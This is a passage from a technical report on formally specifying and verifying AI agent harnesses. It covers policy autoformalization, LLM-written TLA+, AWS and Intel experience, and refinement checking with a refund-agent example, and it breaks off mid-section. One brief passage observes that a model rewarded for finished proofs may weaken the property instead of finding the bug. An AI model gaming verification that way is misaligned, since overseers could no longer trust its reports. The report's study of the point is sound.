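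How much effort the formulas take to write depends heavily on what they describe. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, estimate that an expert needs months to years to model a real concurrent or distributed system. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, which took years of expert work to specify. Rules for agents are usually much smaller. In *Soteria*, writing the 24 to 41 formulas for each domain took a few hours. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compiled an airline policy into 10 rules and a retail policy into 5. First, however, someone had to define conditions such as "the cabin is basic economy" by hand, each with code to evaluate it. There were 34 of these conditions across three domains.

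Checking what the formulas mean is slow because people have to do it. An and colleagues spent "several person-hours" on the Ryanair policy after the software had produced a draft. They also ran their service on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At one minute per rule, a single reading would take about 24 hours and would still miss errors caused by how rules interact.

There is less data on maintenance. Cheng and colleagues call system models notoriously expensive to maintain because the code constantly changes. *NOMOS* repeats most of its automatic checks in milliseconds whenever someone loads an edited rule file. These checks can find a rule that no longer works, but a person still has to decide whether an edited rule means what it should.

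### One sentence, two formulas

According to the Ryanair policy, a passenger may be entitled to a refund if the departure is at least five hours late. An and colleagues found it unclear whether this applies only to passengers who then didn't travel, a condition that the document states for other refunds. The two readings are:

1. delay ≥ 5 ⇒ refund due
2. delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled ⇒ refund due

Both formulas parse and are internally consistent, but they give different results for a passenger who waited six hours and then flew. An agent whose guard follows formula 1 refunds this passenger, while one whose guard follows formula 2 refuses unless another rule grants the refund. A solver can find such a case, but it cannot determine which formula the airline meant.

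How a policy is read can also change a measured result. Yu and colleagues counted how often an agent broke a simulated airline's rules when the policy was only in its prompt. When they read the clause on user confirmation strictly, 66.3% of the calls that changed data broke a rule. When they let one confirmation cover a batch of calls, 36.8% did.

Other formulas are wrong, and a solver may not detect that either. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example of a translation that changes "greater than" to "less than". The solver finds both versions satisfiable, so its verdict does not distinguish them.

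### How accurately models translate rules

Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. Their main figure comes from the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL were correct, with models that are now several generations old. PDDL describes a problem in two files. One lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the other gives the starting state and the goal. The models received the action file and an English description, and had to write the other file. The problems were about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

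GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote files that parsed in 96.1% of cases. A planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues trained on the task.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well a current model would write an agent's rules. Many of the errors arose because models added object types to the file when the supplied action file had none. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. The benchmark also supplied the preconditions, the equivalent of an agent's guards, so it didn't test whether models could write them. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models must work out the preconditions and effects themselves.

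Dantas and colleagues are cautious about the figure too. They rate evidence with an adaptation of GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each of four possible weaknesses: limitations of the studies, conflicting results, a test setting far from real use, and too little data. The PDDL figure loses three levels and ends at "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce a substantially different number. Seven of the survey's nine main claims have this rating, including the claim that runtime enforcement reaches 100% conformance in closed domains. The other two are rated "Moderate", and one of them is that models write syntactically correct formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events, more than 90% of the time. These ratings are generous, since observational studies start at "Low" under GRADE's own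 guidelines.

Newer results range widely. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators propose temporal formulas, compares the formulas as automata and feeds the differences back until the formulas converge. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict datasets. Before testing, its developers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, which casts doubt on earlier scores on the same benchmarks. AI4FM's *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* tested 30 models on 205 TLA+ specifications, and the best model got 8.6% semantically correct. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% of the results were faithful to the original.

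Accuracy depends on the notation, the task and the quality of the reference answers, so no single percentage applies to a new policy. Far more formulas parsed than had the right meaning in the studies that measured both.

### Compiling a policy document

In *autoformalization*, a language model translates natural-language rules into formal ones. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from An and colleagues, splits a document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each. The service sends error messages back to the model so it can fix its output. The service then merges variables with similar descriptions and joins the rules into one set. To check a chatbot's answer, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, an SMT solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules.

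The test used 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. The service checked each answer three times, using rules that no human had corrected. It wrongly approved bad answers in 10 of 558 checks and confirmed good ones in 169 of 1,131, or 14.9%. The 99.4% "soundness" that An and colleagues report is the share of all checks that did not end in a wrong approval. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so the figure means little without the 14.9%. A panel of three language models acting as judges wrongly approved bad answers in 30 checks and confirmed good ones in 366.

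A chatbot can pass an unconfirmed answer to a human, but an agent that could make only one in seven legitimate calls would be useless. Agents may avoid much of this loss, though. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the share of confirmed good answers from 28.0% to 14.9%, and a tool call's structured arguments need little translation.

The hours of human checking on the Ryanair policy improved the results. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of good answers confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%. About a third of the cases were new to the people who had revised the rules. One recurring error involved exceptions. For example, one rule in the draft said that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and another said that passengers denied boarding get one. Both rules apply to a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated,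 so the solver reported a contradiction, which led the reviewers to the missing exception.

*NOMOS* produces rules for tool calls directly. A program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to one of the predefined conditions and to the tools it should restrict. The model does this five times, and only rules with a majority survive. Ordinary code also compares every candidate with the list of tools and their arguments. Here is what this comparison found:

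| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that rule. A larger model can still make mistakes. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model instead, 6 of its 91 candidates read arguments that their tools didn't have.

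With the repaired rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that were violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, but its task success did not fall.

The comparison code treats each rule separately and cannot check what the rules mean. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules, each blocking the tool that would satisfy the other, and it loaded without errors or warnings. A model checker would be well suited to catching this mistake, because a search of the reachable states would show that neither tool ever becomes available.

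### Models that write TLA+

Specifying a running program is harder than compiling a policy, because the writer must decide which details of the code matter. *SysMoBench* tests how well AI models do this on eleven systems. A model gets the source code and a list of actions to include. Its specification must compile, run in TLC without errors, fit recorded runs of the real system, and satisfy invariants that the benchmark supplies. In the first results, from 2025, models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock with 213 lines of source code. They did poorly on implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, including the 2,159-line implementation in the database Etcd.

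The team published newer results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026). As Tolmach and Klaus summarize them, frontier models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When the team asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft, it produced essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd. In a specification of ZooKeeper, the model stored votes as a set, so old votes remained, while the real code overwrites them. A specification of a company's refund policy might go wrong in the same way, because a model that has read thousands of such policies could easily fill a gap with whatever is usual in them.

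*SysMoBench* supplies the invariants, but in practice someone has to write them too. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne examines a public project with specifications in TLA+ and Alloy, a related language. The Alloy file defines `canImport` to be true if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data has a signature. It then asserts that imports of unsigned data fail under a policy that forbids them, and that imports of signed data succeed. Both assertions follow from the definition, so they can only detect a mistake in that one line. The TLA+ file has an action that sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block" in the same step, and an invariant that detection implies blocking.

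Wayne calls these "obvious" properties and sees them in almost every specification that AI writes. Formal methods are worth the effort for the "subtle" ones, which fail because of concurrency or events several steps apart. Wayne and a client tried and failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property. This evidence comes from one project and a consultant's experience, and Wayne warned that it might be out of date by June. Experts also got better results from the same models, which suggests that expertise still matters.

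A weak property that passes guarantees very little, but formalizing a system can expose bugs even when the properties are weak. Anthropic's formalization of its Agent SDK in September led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus attribute such finds to the way formalizing forces a person or a model to reason explicitly about behavior and assumptions.

### Testing the specification

People who cannot read formulas can still judge examples. A refund manager can label "A logs in and gets o1 refunded" as allowed and "A logs in and gets o2 refunded" as forbidden, and a program can compare the labels with what the specification allows. The most useful examples are those for which plausible formulas give different results, like the passenger who was delayed for six hours and then flew. When its translations of an answer differ, Amazon's service displays two of them and a case where they give different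 results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses the same idea to find ambiguous requirements, by looking for non-equivalent formal versions of one requirement.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes a check that needs no labels. A model formalizes a statement, translates the formula back into English and formalizes the result again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the meaning changed at some step. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the meaning was preserved, because a model may make the same mistake twice.

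Recordings of past runs can serve as rough labels for which calls a rule should allow. Yu and colleagues replay new rules on runs that an unrestricted agent completed successfully, and flag a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool. A few refusals don't show that a rule is wrong, because a successful run may still contain a forbidden call. This test exposed a serious error in rules for a telephone company. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, and refused 47 of 49 requests that looked legitimate.

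Examples test the rules. To test the properties, the tester deliberately removes or alters one condition, runs the checker again and expects a violation. Software testers call this *mutation testing*. It revealed the missing property on double payment in the two-customer shop.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions in simulated infrastructure work, such as restarting jobs and deleting files. The complete guard let no unsafe change through. For most of the models tested, 8.3% of decisions led to an unsafe change when the guard lacked its clause on authorization, 6.8% when it lacked the one on the operation's preconditions, and 4.2% when it lacked the one on duplicates. But the complete guard stopped none of five additional hazards that it didn't mention. Mutation testing cannot reveal such gaps, because it works by removing existing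 conditions and the guard had none for these hazards.

Checking coverage clause by clause can catch some omissions. *NOMOS* stores the original policy sentence with each rule, so it is easy to list the sentences that have no rule. Some of these, such as instructions about tone, don't need one, but others point to a missing variable. In *NeuroSTAR*'s tests on driving law, the main limitation was that the available basic terms could not express the law's provisions. Coverage of actions matters too. *SysMoBench* records which actions TLC executed, and an action that never runs may have a guard that is never true.

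A property can also pass because the situation it describes never arises. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics, in which a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the claim became provable. For any property of the form "if P, then Q", the writer should therefore check that P can happen, by declaring "P never happens" as an invariant, as with B's refund of o2.

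The assertions about `canImport` pass this check, since both signed and unsigned data can occur. They also catch some deliberately introduced errors. For example, if `canImport` is always true, the assertion about unsigned data fails. But they repeat the definition they are supposed to test. It helps to derive the property from the policy without looking at the guard, and preferably to have a different person write it. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they scored outcomes against a table of requirements that they had implemented separately from the guards. `WithinBudget`, which limits what two agents may spend together, is a more useful property. Each agent checks the limit before it pays, so the property fails only when both agents check before either pays.

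## What companies report from using these methods

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has published the fullest account of the effort these methods take and the errors they find. Its engineers began using TLA+ in 2011, mainly to look for the errors Wayne calls subtle. Intel's chip designers had started earlier. The reports about agent software date from 2026 and are much shorter.

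### Amazon's first ten systems

AWS runs storage and database services that keep copies of customers' data on many machines. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), six of its engineers report that they already used design reviews, code reviews, stress tests and deliberately injected faults, but subtle errors still got through. Some of these errors were in the design, and the code reproduced them.

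By 2015, seven Amazon teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. An earlier version of the article, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues' *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists six of the specifications. Some are written in PlusCal, which is closer to an ordinary programming language and is automatically translated into TLA+.

| System | Part specified | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
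| S3 (object storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug |
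| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug; confirmed an aggressive optimization |

The shortest specification exposed as many bugs as the longest. The team missed the liveness bug because they had checked only safety properties.

DynamoDB is the best-documented case. Tim Rath, who designed its replication, had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines with eight cores each, found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data if it interleaved with other work. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps, so Apalache's default ten-step search would have missed it. Newcombe and colleagues report that AWS had often seen equally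 complicated combinations of events in production.

Bogdan Munteanu specified an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. Learning TLA+ and writing the specification took him two weeks, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC found that the same problem could still occur through a different sequence of steps. A stronger fix then passed TLC's check.

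Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level of seniority learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results within two to three weeks, some of them in their evenings and weekends. Wayne uses a round figure of 80 hours, which equals two full-time weeks.

The engineers attribute part of the benefit to the order in which they work when using TLA+. They used to design the normal case first and then think of what could go wrong, usually stopping well before they reached rare combinations of events. With TLA+, they first write down what must be true of the system and what the design assumes about its environment, for example that a process keeps its data unless it restarts. They then add an action for each event the design has to survive, including disk errors, crashes, restarts and interventions by human operators.

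The specifications also remained useful after launch. When Rath later designed a feature for moving data between data centers, he added it to the existing specification, and TLC found a subtle bug in his first design. Other teams removed locks or relaxed the ordering of messages, which they would not have dared to do without checking the changes first. These gains offset some of the effort of keeping a specification up to date.

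### What TLA+ was not good for

Newcombe and colleagues describe a type of failure that they could not find this way. A server pauses briefly, perhaps to clean up its memory, and clients that get no answer in time send their requests again. The extra requests slow the server further, so more clients time out and retry. Every component follows its design and the system eventually makes progress, but it is unavailable to customers. TLA+ can express a maximum response time as a safety property, but AWS's disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee one, so the property would be unrealistic.

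They also report that engineers new to TLA+ most often ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design. Their answer is "we do not know". They argue that the work is still worthwhile, because if the design is wrong, code that carefully implements it will be wrong too, and programmers who compare the code with the design will think the code is correct. Programmers can also add an invariant from the specification to the program as an assertion, which the program tests as it runs.

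The engineers warn that a specification describes a model of the system, and that deciding what the model must include takes practice. They also caution that they looked only for practical benefits in their own field and did not survey the alternatives.

### How Amazon's practice changed

Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) covers the following decade. Brooker, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, now reports with Desai that many engineers beyond the first teams struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it, because it looks more like mathematics than like the languages they program in. This need not contradict the two to three weeks reported in 2015, since the early users were probably not typical. They had either taught themselves out of interest or had an urgent design problem.

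AWS responded with P, a language it has developed since 2019. In P, a design is a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how most of Amazon's developers already think about their services. A P version of the refund agent might have one machine for the harness, one for the payment service and one for the customer's session, each with code that runs when a message arrives. A checker explores the orders in which messages can arrive. Teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora (a relational database) and EC2 (rented servers) have used P.

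The S3 team used P when it moved the service from eventual to strong consistency. Under eventual consistency, a program that stores a new version of an object and immediately reads it may get the old version, whereas strong consistency ensures that it gets the new one. The change required difficult revisions to the protocol behind S3's index, and Brooker and Desai report that P helped eliminate several design bugs early on. A guard that checks an agent's actions against an eventually consistent store has the same problem, because it may miss a refund that the agent issued a moment ago.

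Formal models also helped engineers make systems faster. When engineers used P and TLA+ to model how Aurora commits transactions across machines, they saw a way to reduce the network round trips from 2 to 1.5 without giving up any safety property.

Most of AWS's other additions run the actual code. Deterministic simulation runs a whole distributed system in a single thread, and the test controls timing, message order and all other sources of randomness. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. To test the version of Aurora that splits a database across machines, engineers generated random queries and compared its answers with those of the ordinary version. Fault injection causes failures on purpose, and Amazon's store ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. PObserve, a tool from 2023, compares the logs of running systems with their P specifications. For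 a few security-critical components, such as the permission language Cedar, AWS also used mathematical proof.

The retry problem of 2015 is now called a *metastable failure*, an overload from which a system does not recover until someone reduces the load far below normal. Brooker and Desai count it among the main causes of cloud outages. They study it with simulations, some of which reuse existing TLA+ and P models and add probabilities to estimate response times. The simulations produce statistics, which an ordinary TLC run cannot, but the tools are at an early stage and the modeling takes a lot of work.

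Brooker and Desai reported that, after fifteen years of investment, the main obstacles were still a steep learning curve, the expertise needed to use the tools, and academic interfaces. They expected language models to help by writing specifications.

### Intel's chips

Hardware engineers adopted TLA+ first because recalling a chip is harder than updating a program. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* quotes a 2008 paper by Robert Beers about a new Intel protocol that keeps a processor's caches consistent. A verification team specified the protocol before other engineers wrote the register-transfer code that describes the circuit. The team filed 45 issues that needed special attention, and a design lead credited it with finding "hundreds of bugs".

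The paper also roughly compares bug rates across the chip. The part the team had checked had the fewest bugs per line of circuit code, even though it was new. This is better evidence than an anecdote, but a part with a dedicated verification team probably gets more attention in other ways too.

In the areas the team had covered, only one microarchitecture bug reached the finished silicon. The team had accepted an unfounded claim that the logic involved would never interact with certain other protocols. This is the same type of mistake as leaving Transfer out of the two-customer shop.

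### Claude and the Agent SDK

Boris Cherny described the Claude Opus 5.5 run that produced the 16 sets of fixes to Anthropic's Agent SDK in a September 2026 post. Some of the fixes removed race conditions, which are timing errors like the one with the shared budget. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the run took only a couple of short prompts. The post had about a million views, according to Mészáros and colleagues.

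Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, call the run an excellent way to find bugs but do not think it can establish that the code is correct. Some readers had concluded that verification now took only one prompt. Others had concluded that nobody knew what such proofs verify, and Tolmach and Klaus consider these skeptics half right.

If the checker finds a counterexample, an engineer can try the same steps on the real program. If the program fails, the bug is real, even if the formal model was poor. A result with no counterexample can't be tested this way, so it is only as reliable as the model. For example, the SDK might call a user-supplied function that calls the SDK again before the first call has finished. Tolmach and Klaus warn that Claude's version of the code may assume this never happens. The proofs would then succeed without detecting any bug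 that depends on it.

Someone also has to choose which properties to prove and which assumptions to make. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several threads. Someone must decide whether to prove that items leave in the order they arrived or that no thread corrupts memory, whether the program can run out of memory, and which operations are indivisible. A language model working alone makes these choices too, and if its training rewards finished proofs, it has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Asking a second model to review the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other models had written for Verus, a verification tool for Rust.

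Pi's *agent-formal-verify* (November 2026) packages Cherny's method as reusable instructions. They direct an agent to model selected parts of the code, trace each counterexample to lines of source, and reproduce the bug in the program before fixing it.

Another way to deal with the gap is to prove properties of the program itself, without a separate model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), MongoDB, Datadog and Antithesis keep the separate model and work on connecting it to the code.

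Sixteen fixes from two prompts is a good result. To compare the method with others, one would need to know how serious the bugs were, how many reported errors were false, and how many of the 16 bugs Claude would have found by reading the code carefully.

### A comparison with a control group

In *agentic testing* (2026), Luu made a kind of comparison that company reports lack. Luu had coding agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. Some agents got no instructions about testing, while others got a short instruction to use a named technique or tool, such as fuzzing, TLA+ or Lean. Luu did 160 runs for each instruction and counted how many passed every hidden test.

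Of the 160 agents that Luu told to use TLA+, 159 wrote some kind of model. Luu found no case where a problem in the model led to a change in the Rust code. Only 30 agents modeled the parts of Zstd where bugs were common. As a group, the 160 agents scored slightly above the average of all conditions but below the agents with no instructions, though Luu warns against reading much into the ranking.

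The other formal tools did little better. One agent used Alloy and got a counterexample in which a number overflowed eight bits. The program used 64 bits, so the agent complicated its code to prevent something that could not happen. Some agents used Verus to prove statements that only repeated their own assumptions. Kani, which checks Rust code directly, exposed one non-trivial bug in 160 runs.

A compressor has no concurrent processes or lost messages, so it was a poor task for TLA+, and the method may still work on an agent's harness. But the result shows that telling an agent to use TLA+ is not enough to make it use TLA+ well. Cherny's prompts were also short, but they concerned concurrent software that had races to find. That may explain the difference, though Cherny's run had no control group.

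### How far to trust the reports

Almost all of the company accounts come from people who chose the method and kept using it. Lamport notes that companies usually don't discuss their engineering process and that their specifications are almost always proprietary. He learned about the work at Intel and Amazon because he happened to have contacts there. A team that spends a month on a specification, finds nothing and gives up has little reason to publish. Several of the 2026 authors also have a commercial interest in these methods. Runtime Verification sells audits, and the company that Mészáros and colleagues work for trains models to write specifications and proofs.

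The second company reports the total number of cases as well as the number of successes, which is rare. Mészáros and colleagues report that their software produced more than 3,000 machine-checked proofs from more than 16,000 pairs of TLA+ specifications and properties, or about one proof for every five pairs.

This bias matters less for some claims than for others. A few solid cases are enough to show that model checking can find serious errors that reviews and tests have missed, and there are several. At AWS, Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff independently wrote quite different specifications of one algorithm, and both exposed the same critical bug. Lamport recounts that a TLA+ model revealed a bug in the memory protocol of Microsoft's Xbox 360. IBM, which supplied the chips, first replied that the bug could not happen, but two weeks later agreed that it was real and that IBM's own tests would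 have missed it. Lamport also repeats a story from Wayne about the search engine Elasticsearch, in which an engineer's model revealed a bug that no user had reported. The developers fixed it in the next version, and a user of the old version later reported a failure that matched the model's.

Showing that the method is worth the effort would require different evidence: the average effort involved, a count of abandoned attempts, and an estimate of what the same hours of testing would have found. None of these reports provides it. Rath is convinced that more conventional testing would not have found the 35-step bug. He is probably right, but this is an expert's judgment, and nobody tried the alternative. The strongest statements against the writers' own interest, such as those about the missed liveness bug and the engineers who struggled with TLA+, deserve more weight than the general praise.

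### What carries over to an agent's harness

A harness has many of the problems that AWS used TLA+ to solve. The shared budget was one example. Crashes are another, and they are easy to leave out of a specification. The specification of the two-customer shop treats paying a refund and recording it as one step, but a real harness does them separately and can crash in between. Below, `paid` counts payments for one order and starts at 0, while `waiting` and `recorded` start as false.

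```
Pay ==    /\ ~recorded /\ ~waiting    \* guard: no refund on record
          /\ paid' = paid + 1         \* effect: the money leaves
          /\ waiting' = TRUE          \* the harness awaits the reply
          /\ UNCHANGED recorded

Record == /\ waiting                  \* guard: the reply arrives
          /\ recorded' = TRUE         \* effect: the refund is on record
          /\ waiting' = FALSE
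          /\ UNCHANGED paid

Crash ==  /\ waiting                  \* guard: no reply so far
          /\ waiting' = FALSE         \* effect: the harness forgets it paid
          /\ UNCHANGED <<paid, recorded>>

PaidOnce == paid <= 1
```

TLC finds the trace Pay, Crash, Pay, which refunds the customer twice. Recording the refund before paying it would prevent this, but a crash between the two steps could then leave the refund recorded as paid when the customer had received nothing. `PaidOnce` would still pass, and only a liveness property would reveal the problem. AWS missed the bug in its lock manager for the same reason. A better repair is to number each refund request and have the payment service ignore repeated numbers. `Pay` then sets `paid' = 1`, and none of the four reachable states has a second payment.

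Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues in which mishandled non-fatal errors had triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined. A tool call that times out is a non-fatal error.

Engineers should also run the checker on their fixes. Munteanu's team reviewed its first fix, but the fix was still wrong. Jason Gustafson, who found four gaps in the replication protocol of the messaging system Kafka, told Lamport that his own first attempt at a fix had a subtle bug. When a language model writes 16 fixes at once, rerunning the checker on the changed design takes comparatively little work.

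The problems AWS has had with retries could also occur with agents. If a slow tool makes hundreds of agents repeat their calls, the repeated calls can keep it overloaded even though every harness follows its specification. TLC would not detect this, so engineers also need load tests or simulations.

None of these reports covers the language model's own choices. The specifications at AWS describe programs, and if a program departs from its design, an engineer can find the line responsible and correct it. Cherny's run also checked code, in this case the code around the model. If customer A owns two orders and asks for a refund on a broken lamp, the agent may refund A's other order instead, even though the guard holds and the harness pays exactly once.

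The closest precedent at AWS is Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines on shared hardware. AWS cannot know what a customer's software will do, so its engineers used Kani to prove that key properties of the boundary between that software and the host hold whatever the software attempts. A harness can confine a language model in the same way. The proof does not show that the customer's software does anything useful. AWS can leave that to the customer, but a shop that deploys a refund agent also needs the agent to refund the right order.

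## Keeping the specification and the running code in agreement

A harness can confine a language model to a verified design only if the harness's own code follows that design. Amazon's engineers admitted in 2015 that they did not know whether their code followed their verified designs. Engineers can now check this in several ways, ranging from comparing logs to proving theorems about machine code. All of them require an exact definition of what it means for a program to follow a design.

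### One refund, two payments

For a single order, the design of the refund agent needs only one variable, which starts at 0, and one action:

```
Refund == /\ refunds = 0             \* guard: no refund so far
          /\ refunds' = 1            \* effect: the customer has the money
```

The real harness needs several steps for this. It sends a request to a payment service on another machine. If no reply arrives in time, it sends the request again, although the service may already have paid. In a more detailed specification, `sent` counts the requests sent, `handled` counts those the service has dealt with, `paid` counts the payments, and `done` records whether the harness has seen a reply. The counts start at 0 and `done` starts as false.

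```
Send ==   /\ ~done /\ sent < 2       \* guard: no reply yet, one retry at most
          /\ sent' = sent + 1        \* effect: a request goes out
          /\ UNCHANGED <<handled, paid, done>>

Handle == /\ handled < sent          \* guard: a request is waiting
          /\ handled' = handled + 1
          /\ paid' = paid + 1        \* effect: the money leaves
          /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, done>>

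Reply ==  /\ handled > 0 /\ ~done    \* guard: the service has answered
          /\ done' = TRUE            \* effect: the harness stops sending
          /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, handled, paid>>
```

A detailed system *refines* a design if the design allows everything the detailed system can do. Here the two have different variables, so comparing them requires a *refinement mapping*, which computes each variable of the design from the variables of the detailed system. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out this theory in the late 1980s. For safety properties, the mapping must take every starting state of the detailed system to a starting state of the design, and every step must either map to a step the design allows or leave the design's variables unchanged.

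The obvious mapping is `refunds` = `paid`. In the following run, the first reply is late:

| Step | `sent` | `handled` | `paid` | `refunds` | In the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Starting state |
| Send | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Handle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refund |
| Send | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Handle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not allowed |

The last step raises `refunds` from 1 to 2, but the design's only action can occur only when it is 0, so the refinement fails. Murat Demirbas, who worked on *TLAPS-Bench*, explains that refinement in TLA+ means the formula for the detailed specification implies the formula for the design. TLC can therefore check it like any other property. Here TLC has to search only nine reachable states, two of which contain a second payment.

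The repair is the same as for a harness that crashes after paying. Every retry carries the same request number, called an *idempotency key*, and the payment service ignores repeats. The effect of `Handle` on `paid` becomes `paid' = 1`. The first `Handle` now maps to `Refund`, and every other step maps to no change. The mapping passes both tests, however many retries the harness makes.

The result also depends on the mapping. Suppose the engineer had computed `refunds` from the harness's own records, as 1 if `done` is true and 0 otherwise. `Reply` would then count as the refund, both payments would map to no change, and the faulty version would pass. A person has to check that the mapping refers to what the rule is about, here the money.

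An agent can also cause a retry to carry a different key. After a timeout, the harness may return an error to the language model, which may then propose the same refund in a new tool call. If the harness creates a key for each tool call, the service receives two different keys and pays twice. Because this shop allows at most one refund per order, the harness can use the order number as the key. The service must also check and store the key in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it may treat the key as unused for two simultaneous requests, the same kind of error that occurred when two agents shared a budget.

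Specifications of large systems can also omit details of how the code runs. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, uses several concurrent operations to carry out what its protocol describes as one indivisible action. Checking a specification of the protocol alone cannot reveal bugs that arise between those operations. The paper also reports similar gaps in the TLA+ specifications of MongoDB, etcd, TiDB, Cosmos DB and Microsoft's CCF.

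A harness that never pays anyone refines the refund design too, so the design also needs a liveness property.

### Four ways to compare them

Engineers can compare a program with its specification before, during or after a run:

| Method | What it compares with the specification | Which runs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the code | The program itself | All runs, within the proof's assumptions |
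| Tests generated from the model | The program's behavior on paths taken from the specification | The paths in the tests, usually from a small instance |
| Trace validation | Logs of the program | The runs that somebody recorded |
| Monitor derived from the specification | Each step before it happens | Every run that passes through the monitor |

A proof that the code implements the specification gives the strongest result but has traditionally taken too much work. In *Trace Validation for TLA+*, Merz says that refinement proofs for real programs are tedious, if they are possible at all. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

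*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) explains that generated tests and trace validation work in opposite directions. A generated test fails if the program cannot follow a path that the specification contains, while trace validation fails if the program has done something that the specification doesn't allow. The second kind of failure matters more for limiting an agent. Generated tests can also catch it when the specification determines the result of each operation, because a program that returns a different result no longer follows the path.

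Generated tests require control over anything that could change the program's behavior between runs, such as the order in which threads run. Davis mentions a later system, SandTable, that gets this control by intercepting the program's calls to the operating system. Trace validation doesn't need this control, but it requires good logs. A monitor also compares the program's behavior with the specification, but it does so before a step is taken, so it can refuse the step.

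### Checking a log

*Trace validation* has four steps:

1. Engineers instrument the program. They find the places in the code that correspond to actions in the specification and add a logging statement at each one.
2. They run the program and collect the logs from all machines in a single order.
3. A script, or the logging statement itself, maps the program's data to the variables of the specification.
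4. A model checker searches for a path through the specification that agrees with every line of the log.

Suppose the specification of the refund harness includes the idempotency key, but a programmer has mistakenly written code that creates a new key for every retry. A run with one late reply might produce this log:

```
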